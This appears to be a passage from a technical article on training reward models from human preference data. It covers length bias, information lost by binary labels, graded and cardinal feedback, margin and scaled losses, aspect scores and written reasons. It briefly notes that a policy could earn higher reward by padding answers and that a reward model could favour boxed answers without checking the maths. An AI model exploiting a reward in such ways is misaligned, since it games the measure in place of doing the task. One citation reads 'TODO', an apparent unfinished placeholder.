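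Their own reward model works in two stages. From an input *x*, the first stage predicts *M* separate attributes, such as whether an image is distorted or photorealistic. The second combines them into an overall score:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; (s^1, \ldots, s^M) \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \tilde{s}$$

Engineers call this a concept bottleneck, because the overall score depends on the input only through the listed attributes. It lets a developer inspect the reasons for a score, but the objection to fixed lists applies directly. If people care about composition and no listed attribute reflects it, the second stage can't account for it, however much data the developer collects. An auxiliary loss like WebGPT's carries much less of this risk, since the main score can still draw on anything in the text, but that score may make little use of what the model learns from the extra target. The same aspect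 ratings could therefore make the score worse in a concept bottleneck and have no effect on it when used in an auxiliary loss.

The attributes people want also vary with the person and the purpose. Collins and colleagues imagine someone who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation but less realistic ones for a fun T-shirt. A high rating for photorealism should raise the overall score for the presentation and lower it for the T-shirt. A developer who collects the ratings without recording the purpose may average the two cases and conclude that realism hardly matters.

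Collins and colleagues give each attribute its own collection cost, but assume in their main calculations that all these costs are equal. On that assumption, a budget for 13,000 judgements would cover overall scores for 13,000 images, or an overall score and twelve attribute ratings for each of 1,000 images. The attribute ratings are therefore worth collecting only if they help at least as much as overall scores for another 12,000 images would.

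Collins and colleagues listed possible explanations for why their detailed model did worse than expected, and these also help in interpreting other failures. The overall scores might have mixed judgements made for different purposes. The attribute labels came from AI models and might not have matched what people would have said. The reward model might have been too simple. Or the attributes might have added nothing, which is the only one of these explanations that counts against the detail itself. WebGPT's result is ambiguous in the same way.

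A developer can also turn written comments into yes-or-no answers about whether a response satisfies a stated principle, as *RLBFF* (2025) proposes. The rater's comment on the rice answers might yield a "no" for B on "gives safe storage advice" and a "yes" on "offers practical tips". Each answer carries at most one bit, but the developer knows which principle it is about. The format does not need a second response for comparison, so it suits online comments, whose writers have usually seen only one response.

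The view that "it depends" can fit any experimental result after the fact, so it is useful only if its proponents specify beforehand when detail should help. For example, detail should help when the choices alone don't distinguish between the possible reasons for them.

### When the better answers are also longer

Length is a well-known complication in preference data. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes length bias as the tendency for longer responses to win regardless of content. If raters usually prefer answers that are both more accurate and longer, a developer can't tell from that alone whether the raters are rewarding accuracy or length.

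A small version of the Bradley-Terry model makes the problem exact. Consider only pairs with one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and let *l* be 1 if the accurate answer is longer, −1 if it is shorter, and 0 if the two are equally long. The chance that the accurate answer wins is

$$P(\text{accurate answer wins}) = \sigma(w_A + w_L\, l)$$

where *w<sub>A</sub>* is the weight that raters give to accuracy and *w<sub>L</sub>* the weight they give to length. Now suppose that the accurate answer is the longer one in every pair, and that it wins 88 per cent of the time. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the data tell the developer that the two weights add up to 2. They contain nothing about how to divide that sum.

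| Weights in the reward model | Accurate answer is longer | Accurate answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 2, length 0 | Wins 88% | Wins 88% |
| Accuracy 1, length 1 | Wins 88% | Wins 50% |
| Accuracy 0, length 2 | Wins 88% | Wins 12% |

All three reward models fit the data equally well and would do equally well on held-out pairs of the same kind. They differ only on kinds of pairs the dataset lacks. A million more comparisons like the existing ones would make the estimate of the sum very precise but wouldn't show how the sum is split.

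Training will still settle on some split between the two weights, for reasons unrelated to what raters wanted. If both weights start at zero and the network represents accuracy and length with equal strength, gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, raises them together until both reach 1. If the network represents length twice as strongly, the weight on length grows twice as fast and each unit of that weight has twice the effect, so length accounts for four-fifths of the score gap. A split in favour of length is quite plausible because length is much easier to measure than factual accuracy. A policy trained on such a reward model could then get a higher reward by padding its answers.

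If the accurate answer is instead the shorter one in half of the pairs, as it is in the rice example, the choices alone can separate the effect of accuracy from that of length, and raters don't have to give reasons. If accurate answers still win 88 per cent of the time in both halves, then *w<sub>A</sub>* + *w<sub>L</sub>* = 2 and *w<sub>A</sub>* − *w<sub>L</sub>* = 2, so length has no weight. If they win 95 per cent of the time when longer and 73 per cent when shorter, the sum is 3 and the difference is 1, so accuracy has a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1.

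Real datasets will usually fall somewhere in between. If *n*<sub>1</sub> pairs have the longer answer accurate and *n*<sub>2</sub> have the shorter one accurate, and raters are about equally consistent on both, the data estimate the weight on length as precisely as an evenly divided dataset of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4\,n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

With 9,900 common pairs and 100 exceptions, this comes to 396. The 10,000 comparisons are then worth about 400 for this purpose, and adding another 100 exceptions would help far more than adding thousands of common pairs.

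Developers who rely on overall choices can partly address this problem. A program can count words, so they can look for exceptional pairs or have raters compare answers of equal length, where *l* is 0 and only accuracy can affect the result. Lambert notes that verbosity is easier to detect and mitigate than many other biases. But developers have to suspect a cause before they can balance a dataset against it, and they may not think to check whether accurate answers also sound more confident or contain more lists.

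Suppose the rater instead highlights one sentence as false in an inaccurate response of eight sentences. All eight are in the same response, so its length can't explain why the rater chose that one. A model that learns to predict the highlights can therefore learn what distinguishes a false sentence, even if every inaccurate response in the dataset was the shorter one in its pair.

But the highlight shows only that the rater thought the sentence was false. The same rater may have noticed the error and still chosen the other answer because it was longer. The developer can use the highlight to reward accuracy directly, but still doesn't know how much each quality counted in the overall choices. To learn why the answer lost, the developer would have to ask raters to mark whatever decided their choice, and trust them to know. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from highlights. If nearly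 all the false sentences in the data contain numbers, it may learn to penalise numbers, and again only more varied examples would correct it.

### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about facts that theory or experiment could establish:

- How much information does the reduction to one bit remove, given that the reward model also receives both texts and thousands of other pairs? The accuracy-and-length example shows that more data can make up for the missing reasons in one dataset and never do so in another.
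- Can reward models put strength ratings, aspect scores and written reasons to use? Better predictions of the annotations themselves would not settle this. The test is whether the model gets better at judging new responses.
- Does it help to know where an error is, or can large reward models and value models locate it well enough from overall scores?
- Is a correction worth more than a label? Changing "up to two weeks" to "three to four days" supplies the right words as well as the location.
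- Do raters agree on the details? Two people may both reject an answer while highlighting different sentences, in which case the extra labels could add more noise than signal.
- What else could the same hours have bought? Even a real improvement from detailed annotation may be smaller than the improvement from spending the time on more comparisons, or on better-chosen ones.

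## How much information a single bit discards

A rater who compares two answers usually has some sense of how much better one is, but binarisation records only which one the rater prefers. A simple statistical model of the rater makes it possible to calculate how much information is lost.

### A choice as the sign of a noisy measurement

Let *d* be the true difference in quality between two responses, and let *z* be the difference that the rater perceives:

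$$z = d + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise ε covers haste, misreading and mood, and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A rater who only picks a winner reports the sign of *z* but not its size.

Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, in this case *d*. It is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the observation changes as *d* changes:

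$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\log p(\text{observation}\mid d)\right)^2\right]$$

With many independent observations, the variance of the best estimate of *d* is about 1 divided by their total information. If each observation carries half as much information, we need twice as many observations to reach the same precision.

The full value has information 1/σ², whatever *d* is. For the sign, the rater picks the first response with probability Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mezghani, Antreich and Nossek (2010), in *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output*, give the information in such a sign for cheap radio receivers that record only whether a signal is positive or negative. Dividing their formula by 1/σ² gives the share that survives:

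$$\frac{I_{\text{sign}}}{I_{\text{full}}} = \frac{\varphi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,[1-\Phi(u)]}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. For two equally good responses, φ(0)² is about 0.159 and the denominator is 0.25, so the share is exactly 2/π, or about 0.64. The last column of the table applies the same method to a rater who can also say "slightly" or "much", with the boundary between the two at a perceived difference of one σ.

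| True difference | Better response wins | Information kept by the choice | Comparisons needed, relative to full values | Information kept by four grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equal) | 0.64 | 1.6 times | 0.88 |
| 1σ | 84% | 0.44 | 2.3 times | 0.78 |
| 2σ | 98% | 0.13 | 7.6 times | 0.46 |

The loss is smallest for close pairs because choices between them respond most to a change in *d*. Raising the difference from 0 to 0.1σ moves the better response's chance of winning from 50 to 54 per cent, while raising it from 2σ to 2.1σ moves that chance only from 97.7 to 98.2 per cent. If nearly everyone picks the same response, the choices can't show whether it is clearly or enormously better.

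Binary choices can reveal the size of the gap between two responses only if the rater's choices are noisy. A rater with no noise would always choose the better response, however small the gap. Mezghani and colleagues calculate that the relative error of an estimate based on signs is lowest when the true value is about 1.6 noise standard deviations from zero, so reducing the noise below that level makes the estimate worse.

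The exact ratios depend on the bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model corresponds to logistic noise, which has somewhat heavier tails and gives shares of 0.75, 0.36 and 0.08 at the same three distances, but the pattern is the same. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) illustrates this pattern with an online shop whose customers skip almost every product they see, so their choices hardly distinguish a product they mildly dislike from one they hate. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

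Both papers propose recovering the lost preference strength from how long people take to decide. In their model, the strength of a preference is proportional to the average choice, with each choice coded as +1 or −1, divided by the average decision time. This requires no extra work from the rater, but it suits images better than text. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the time a person needs before starting to decide may depend on the text itself, so a slow choice may only mean that the answers were long.

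Four grades recover much of the information that a binary choice loses, and further grades add less and less. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) finds that once a scale has many levels, doubling them cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. On this model, a developer has good reason to ask whether a response is slightly or much better, but would gain little more by asking for a score out of 100.

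### A noisy label carries less than one bit

Fisher information measures how much information a label carries about the size of the difference between two responses. Information about the simpler question of which response is better is naturally measured in bits, and a label from a rater who sometimes makes mistakes carries less than one bit.

If WebGPT's raters made their mistakes independently, their 73 per cent agreement implies, as before, that each picked the wrong response with a probability *e* of about 0.16. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, the information in a single label is

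$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect rater's label would provide one bit of information, and a coin toss would provide none. Adding a second rater's label raises the total to only 0.57 bits, because it repeats some of the information in the first.

The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that every rater has the same error rate on every pair, and that raters make mistakes independently. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If raters all favour long answers, they will agree on some wrong choices, which will make the labels look more informative than they are. Uneven difficulty also affects the result. Raters would still agree 73 per cent of the time if 46 per cent of pairs had an obvious winner and they guessed on the rest. The average label would then carry 0.46 bits for anyone who could tell the two kinds of pair apart.

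Under the earlier model, an error rate of 16 per cent corresponds to two responses about one noise standard deviation apart. At that distance, the full perceived value would carry about 0.48 bits of information on which response is better, compared with 0.36 for the choice alone. Binarisation keeps about three-quarters of that information, but less than half of the information on how much better the response is. The importance of this loss depends on whether training needs information on how much better one response is.

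### Asking for more can make raters noisier

These figures rest on the assumption that the choice is a rounded version of a richer answer the rater could have given just as accurately. If that were true, asking for the richer answer could never hurt, since a developer could round it later. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information to it.

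Converting people's scores into comparisons can produce more errors than asking them to compare directly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For city distances, 46 per cent of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17 per cent of the direct ones. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18 and 6 per cent. Direct comparison was more accurate and faster in all seven tasks.

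The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, the task closest to judging chatbot answers. The task had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues measured disagreement between people, which was 31 per cent for scores and 29 per cent for comparisons.

According to the Fisher calculation, a numerical answer about two equally good responses loses its advantage over a choice once its noise is 25 per cent larger. For responses 2σ apart, it keeps some advantage until its noise is almost 2.8 times as large. Strength ratings are also safer than the scores used in these experiments, because a rater can choose a winner first and then say by how much. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one, but this is harder when nobody knows the true quality of an answer.

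### Graded labels in a simulation

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, developed a theory of graded labels for reward models and tested it. They express each grade as a number *Z* from 0 to 1, for example 0.5 for a tie. The loss gives weight *Z* to one response and 1 − *Z* to the other, which extends the half-and-half treatment of ties to every grade. Their one assumption about raters is that the grades are right on average:

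$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

If the share is 80 per cent, a binary label is 1 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. With a tie option, the label could be 1 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the rest, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. A scale that includes 0.8 could give that value every time, with no variance.

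Because the averages match, all these labels would lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, so any benefit from graded labels comes when data is limited. Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement will be, and a tighter guarantee need not mean a more accurate model.

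The researchers used a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. A strong reward model with 27 billion parameters served as an "oracle", giving the probability that the first response in each pair was better. The researchers randomly drew labels with two, three or five levels from these probabilities, then used them to train two much smaller reward models, one based on Llama with one billion parameters and one on Gemma with two billion. They tested these models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

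| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On pairs from the same dataset, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, five feedback levels score 4.3 points higher than two for Llama and 3.5 points higher for Gemma, and the tie option alone accounts for most of that gain.

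This is good evidence that the loss function can use graded labels, but much weaker evidence about human raters. Liu and colleagues drew the labels from the oracle's probabilities, so their assumption about raters was guaranteed to hold. Real raters might avoid the ends of a scale or disagree about what "slightly" means. The temperature used to convert the oracle's scores into probabilities also determined how noisy the binary labels were, and therefore how much graded labels could improve on them. If the temperature had made the oracle nearly certain about every pair, all four kinds of label would have been almost identical.

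A further problem with the RewardBench result is that the small models were trained on the judgements of an oracle that ranked first on that benchmark at the time. Finer labels gave them more information from a larger and better model, a process called knowledge distillation, and Liu and colleagues point out this connection. A human rater who writes "slightly better" isn't giving a precise probability in the same way.

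A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. Including some ties raised accuracy on the original dataset for both models, but the RewardBench results varied with no clear pattern. Dropping the tie option can do harm by making DPO learn a preference that the rater never expressed. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found a pair of responses in the binarised UltraFeedback data that had nearly the same content. GPT-4 had given both 8.5, yet the data marks one as chosen and the other as rejected.

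### What averaging leaves out

Graded answers can also help a developer combine several people's opinions. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then converted the answers to five-point and binary scales.

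The task was to use the answers of a few people in one half of the group to predict how the other half had answered. The simple method took the share of the sample that gave each answer and pulled it towards a typical distribution. To predict how many people would score 2 or below, it counted only how many in the sample had done so. Scores of −5 and 2 therefore had the same effect on that prediction, so averaging reduces each answer to a single bit even when people supply more detail.

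The other method trained a small neural network on the individual answers. The network could learn, for example, that one person is usually harsher than the rest, so a mildly negative score from them suggests that others will be positive. This hardly helped with binary answers, where the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five-point answers it needed about ten, or 44 per cent fewer, and with 11 points it needed 54 per cent fewer. When the goal was only to predict what share of people leaned each way, which is closer to what a reward model learns, it needed 29 per cent fewer people with five-point answers.

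The network also needs training data. In an example with 10,000 questions and 20 people answering each, Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that the overall saving would shrink to 20 per cent, with 160,000 answers needed instead of 200,000.

Participants in this study did not compare chatbot responses, and the researchers did not train a reward model. The network also had the same people's answers to every question. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, from a changing pool of raters, so there are no answers to combine and individual habits are harder to learn. The result does explain how detail can look worthless. If a developer collects five grades but the averaging removes everything except the direction, the extra grades can't improve the outcome.

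### The same choices can support different models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that some of the missing detail can't be replaced by any number of choices. They distinguish ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, from cardinal feedback, which also gives the size of each difference. The arguments so far treat the missing detail as a loss of efficiency that more comparisons could make up for.

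Suppose a developer must choose between two models whose answers differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the safe storage time for cooked rice but writes a dull limerick. Model 2 says the rice keeps for two weeks but writes a funny limerick. Raters prefer Model 1's food advice and Model 2's limerick.

| | Value of the safer rice answer | Value of the funnier limerick | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
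| Developer of a cooking assistant | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer of a comedy app | 2 | 5 | Model 2 |

Both developers would record the same two preference pairs, so any training algorithm that receives only those pairs must pick the same model for both developers. That model will be wrong for one of them. This proves Whitfill and Slocum's theorem that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

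The argument matters only if training has to make trade-offs. A model that could write both the safe advice and the funny limerick would satisfy both developers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in general terms that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs occur. They followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher than it began on 27 per cent of them.

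The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one answer is from how consistently people choose it, but that consistency doesn't measure how important the improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that corrects an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The same objection applies to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that raters should take "slightly better" to mean that 75 per cent of people would agree, because even a small improvement can be one that everyone prefers.

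The theorem still partly applies to ordinary strength grades. "Much better" could cover both a 10-point and a 100-point improvement, and raters may use it for a limerick that is much better only by the standards of limericks. To get a scale that means the same thing for every prompt, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much money they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse. They collected over 25,000 judgements, and the raters said naming a price added 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each comparison. A modified version of DPO then trained the gap between the two responses to match the price.

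In the most direct test, raters compared pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. This result supports the argument, although the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

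With a real seven-billion-parameter model, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6 and 51.1 per cent. Weighting each case by its price gave 56.7 per cent for training on prices and 52.8 for DPO. DPO did better on style, by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent. The theory predicts this pattern, because training on prices should give up small improvements for large ones. The sizes of these differences are less reliable. With a weaker penalty β, the price-trained model led by 15 points on the unweighted measure, and with a stronger one the two tied. The methods also use different loss functions, so part of the difference may not come from the prices.

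Developers can also set priorities without asking raters, by including more medical prompts or giving safety-related pairs extra weight. This works if they know beforehand which improvements matter most. A price or a grade is more useful for serious mistakes in responses to ordinary-looking prompts that nobody thought to put in a special category.

### Information that training can't use

A richer label improves the reward model only if the loss function has a place for it. The figure of 0.78 for four grades at 1σ assumes that the statistician knows where raters draw the line between "slightly" and "much" and uses the correct probability for each grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes a loss that comes close to this. It gives the reward model a set of ordered thresholds ζ<sub>k</sub> and sets

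$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma\big(\zeta_k - [r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

The grades run from "second response much better" to "first response much better". The model learns the thresholds between grades along with the scores, so it can adapt if raters say "much better" readily. Under a margin loss, the developer sets the gaps, and badly chosen gaps can distort scores that training on the choices alone would have got right.

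The calculations also reduce each comparison to a single number, *d*. A highlight on "up to two weeks" may reveal little about the size of *d* even though it identifies the false claim, so the ratios above don't measure the highlight's value.

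## Whether strength ratings, aspect scores and written reasons improve reward models

Strength ratings, aspect scores and written reasons describe a response as a whole, so a reward model can learn from them and still give each response a single score. Several teams have tested whether this feedback makes the score more accurate, but far fewer have tested whether it leads to a better policy.

### Preference strength

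Meta's *margin loss* is the best-known way to train on preference strength. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a margin *m* from the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

A stronger preference gets a larger margin. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 without a margin. With a margin of 3, it is 1.31, the same loss as if the chosen response trailed by one point with no margin. Training therefore keeps widening the gap even though the order is already right. If raters score each response separately, the margin can be the difference between their scores. In Lambert's example, scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

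Meta's raters graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness. The table shows how often each version agreed with the rater on held-out comparisons.

| Margins, from strongest grade to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
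|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The overall gain is at most half a percentage point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 batches of data, so the test set had at most about 14,000 comparisons. If the two reward models disagree on 10 per cent of them, as assumed for WebGPT, a gain of half a point falls just short of statistical significance.

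The gain is larger, at 1.3 to 1.6 points, on pairs where one response was significantly better. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the chat model. But the margins, especially the large ones, pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes. The team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and suggested more work on calibrating the scores.

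It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the raters' grades. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a margin as a common extension of the loss, but uses the same *m* for every pair. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports benefits from margins based on the reward model's own confidence, which avoid the cost of human grading. Neither method uses grades of preference strength, so requiring a wider gap between reward scores may help a little by itself. Touvron and colleagues could have checked this by giving every pair the same margin or shuffling the margins among pairs, but they reported no such test.

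Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. This fits the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which graded labels help only while data is limited, although they studied a different loss.

The mix of pairs may also have contributed. As Llama 2 improved during the project, raters found its responses harder to tell apart and labeled a growing share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure", which had a margin of zero. If the trend continued with Llama 3, the margin would have affected a shrinking share of pairs, whatever the size of the dataset.

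*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, compared several losses on a much smaller dataset. Raters scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. Three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three closest grades and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no overall winner, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

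They used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the margin loss, and a new "scaled" loss that multiplies the plain one by the strength grade:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad m \in \{1, 2, 3\}$$

A "much better" pair then counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes apart the two scores of a "much better" pair, given the gap the reward model has already learned.

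| Loss | No gap yet | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Margin, *m* = 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Scaled, *m* = 3 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The scaled loss changes the reward model most while the order of the two responses is in doubt, and less once the model ranks them correctly. The margin loss is still widening the gap between their scores at five points, which may explain the extreme scores in Llama 2.

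The scaled loss also makes the gap reflect how much people care, as well as how often they choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum found that ordinary preference pairs don't distinguish between the two. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, 60 per cent of the labels call A "much better" and 40 per cent call B "slightly better". The plain loss gives A a lead of 0.4 points, and the scaled loss gives it a lead of 1.5.

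Wang and colleagues also trained regression models, which predict the ratings of each response directly. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The team tested them on RewardBench, which has a "Chat-Hard" category that tests whether a reward model can tell a great answer from a good one.

| Training method | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
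|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
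| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The benefit of strength grades evidently also depends on the form of the loss. The same grades added 1.2 points with the scaled loss and nothing overall with the margin loss. Too much data can't explain why the margin loss failed here, since Meta had collected about 200 times as many comparisons for Llama 2.

Regression did about as well as the scaled loss, which makes sense because the difference between two ratings also measures how strongly one response is preferred. That difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the raters' strength grades. The two kinds of label aren't interchangeable, though. Raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, and the best model in the table was trained on both kinds of label.

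These differences are small and have no error bars, and the benchmark has known flaws. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA project, stopped using RewardBench because the best models scored above 95 per cent and some questions contained clues to the correct answer. In some maths questions, for example, the correct response had its answer in a box and the wrong one had it under a heading, so a reward model could learn to prefer the box without checking the maths. The evidence weakly favours using strength grades on a dataset of a few thousand pairs.

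### Aspect scores

The regression models also provide a small test of aspect ratings. The model trained on all five ratings scored slightly lower overall than the one trained on helpfulness alone (92.4 against 93.0), and it needs weights to combine its five predicted scores into a single reward. But it scored 1.3 points higher on Chat-Hard, so the extra ratings may contain useful information, and combining them with fixed weights may work poorly elsewhere.

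Collins and colleagues tested aspect scores more thoroughly, using about 5,000 images that AI had generated from more than 1,300 text prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they would be with it as a phone background, a T-shirt design or part of a presentation. The researchers averaged these ratings and converted the result to "good" or "bad". One reward model learned to predict this verdict directly. Others used the concept bottleneck, predicting up to twelve attributes and computing the verdict from those alone.

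The attribute labels came from AI models. One model answered yes-or-no questions about eight qualities, such as whether the image was distorted, photorealistic, captivating or funny. An automated question-and-answer system provided the other four labels by checking whether the image matched the nouns, adjectives, verbs and spatial relations in the prompt.

The reward model trained only on overall verdicts predicted the verdicts on new images better than the one that used attributes. This was true with the same number of training images, and the advantage was larger with the same number of labels. Adding the four prompt-matching attributes to the eight visual ones narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

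Collins and colleagues then tested whether people would notice the difference. They generated new images, picked 194 pairs on which the two reward models strongly disagreed, and had three people judge each pair. The judges agreed with the model trained on overall verdicts in 25.6 per cent of judgements and with the model trained on attributes in 24.9 per cent. They were unsure in the remaining 49.5 per cent.

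If all three people judged every pair, the two models differed by only about four votes out of 582. The first model received about 51 per cent of the votes that expressed a preference, with a margin of error of roughly six points, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either model. But these were the pairs where the models disagreed most, so the difference in prediction accuracy apparently mattered little to people looking at the images.

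The second experiment removed the doubt about which attributes matter. Collins and colleagues replaced human opinion with a fixed rule that called an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. They then compared four reward models:

- The model trained only on the final verdict provided the baseline.
- With labels for the three attributes in the rule, a model did better than the baseline.
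- Adding the other attributes to those three made little further difference.
- With labels for only the attributes outside the rule, a model did much worse than the baseline.

The model with the wrong attributes relied on the nearest substitutes, such as "captivating" where the rule used "visually compelling". A reward model like this can look reasonable on inspection and still miss part of what people wanted.

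The positive result is less informative because the researchers built the rule from the same AI-made labels they gave to the successful model, so those labels were correct by definition. A person's rating for "chaotic" might be noisy or have little to do with whether that person likes the image.

Neither experiment trained a reward model on attributes that people had rated, so neither can show how much human aspect ratings help. An AI model that labels an image as captivating has no information about what the nine people who rated the image thought of it. Its labels may help a small network learn visual concepts, but they can't restore information that the raters' overall scores left out. The experiments are better evidence about model design, because they show that forcing the final score to depend on a list of attributes is risky unless the list is nearly complete.

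When Meta's raters compared responses for safety for Llama 2, they also recorded whether both responses were safe, only the preferred one was, or neither was. Touvron and colleagues used these labels in an auxiliary loss that trained the reward model to separate safe from unsafe responses. The reward model could also use anything else in the text.

Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent, but the share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed threshold rose from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent. This is plausible because preference pairs affect only the difference between two scores. Safety labels can teach the reward model to score both responses low when both are unsafe, which a preference between them can't do.

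The fixed level was useful to Meta because, during reinforcement learning, the policy's reward came from the safety model if a response scored below a set safety threshold, and otherwise usually from the helpfulness model. The result still needs some caution because Touvron and colleagues did not report how many safe responses fell below the threshold in this test, and lowering every score would also catch more unsafe responses. Even so, if WebGPT's auxiliary loss had brought a similar benefit, a test of accuracy on pairs could have missed most of it.

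### Written reasons

HelpSteer2-Preference also tested human explanations directly. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and two responses, write a justification like the raters' justifications, and then name the better response. They compared it with a model that only named the better response.

| What the model learned to write | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| No training on these judgements | 84.0 |
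| Full justification, then the winner | 88.1 |
| One-sentence statement of preference | 88.4 |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0 |

Training helped in every case, but it helped most without the written reasons. All these models scored lower than the scaled Bradley-Terry model, which scores each response separately and reached 92.7.

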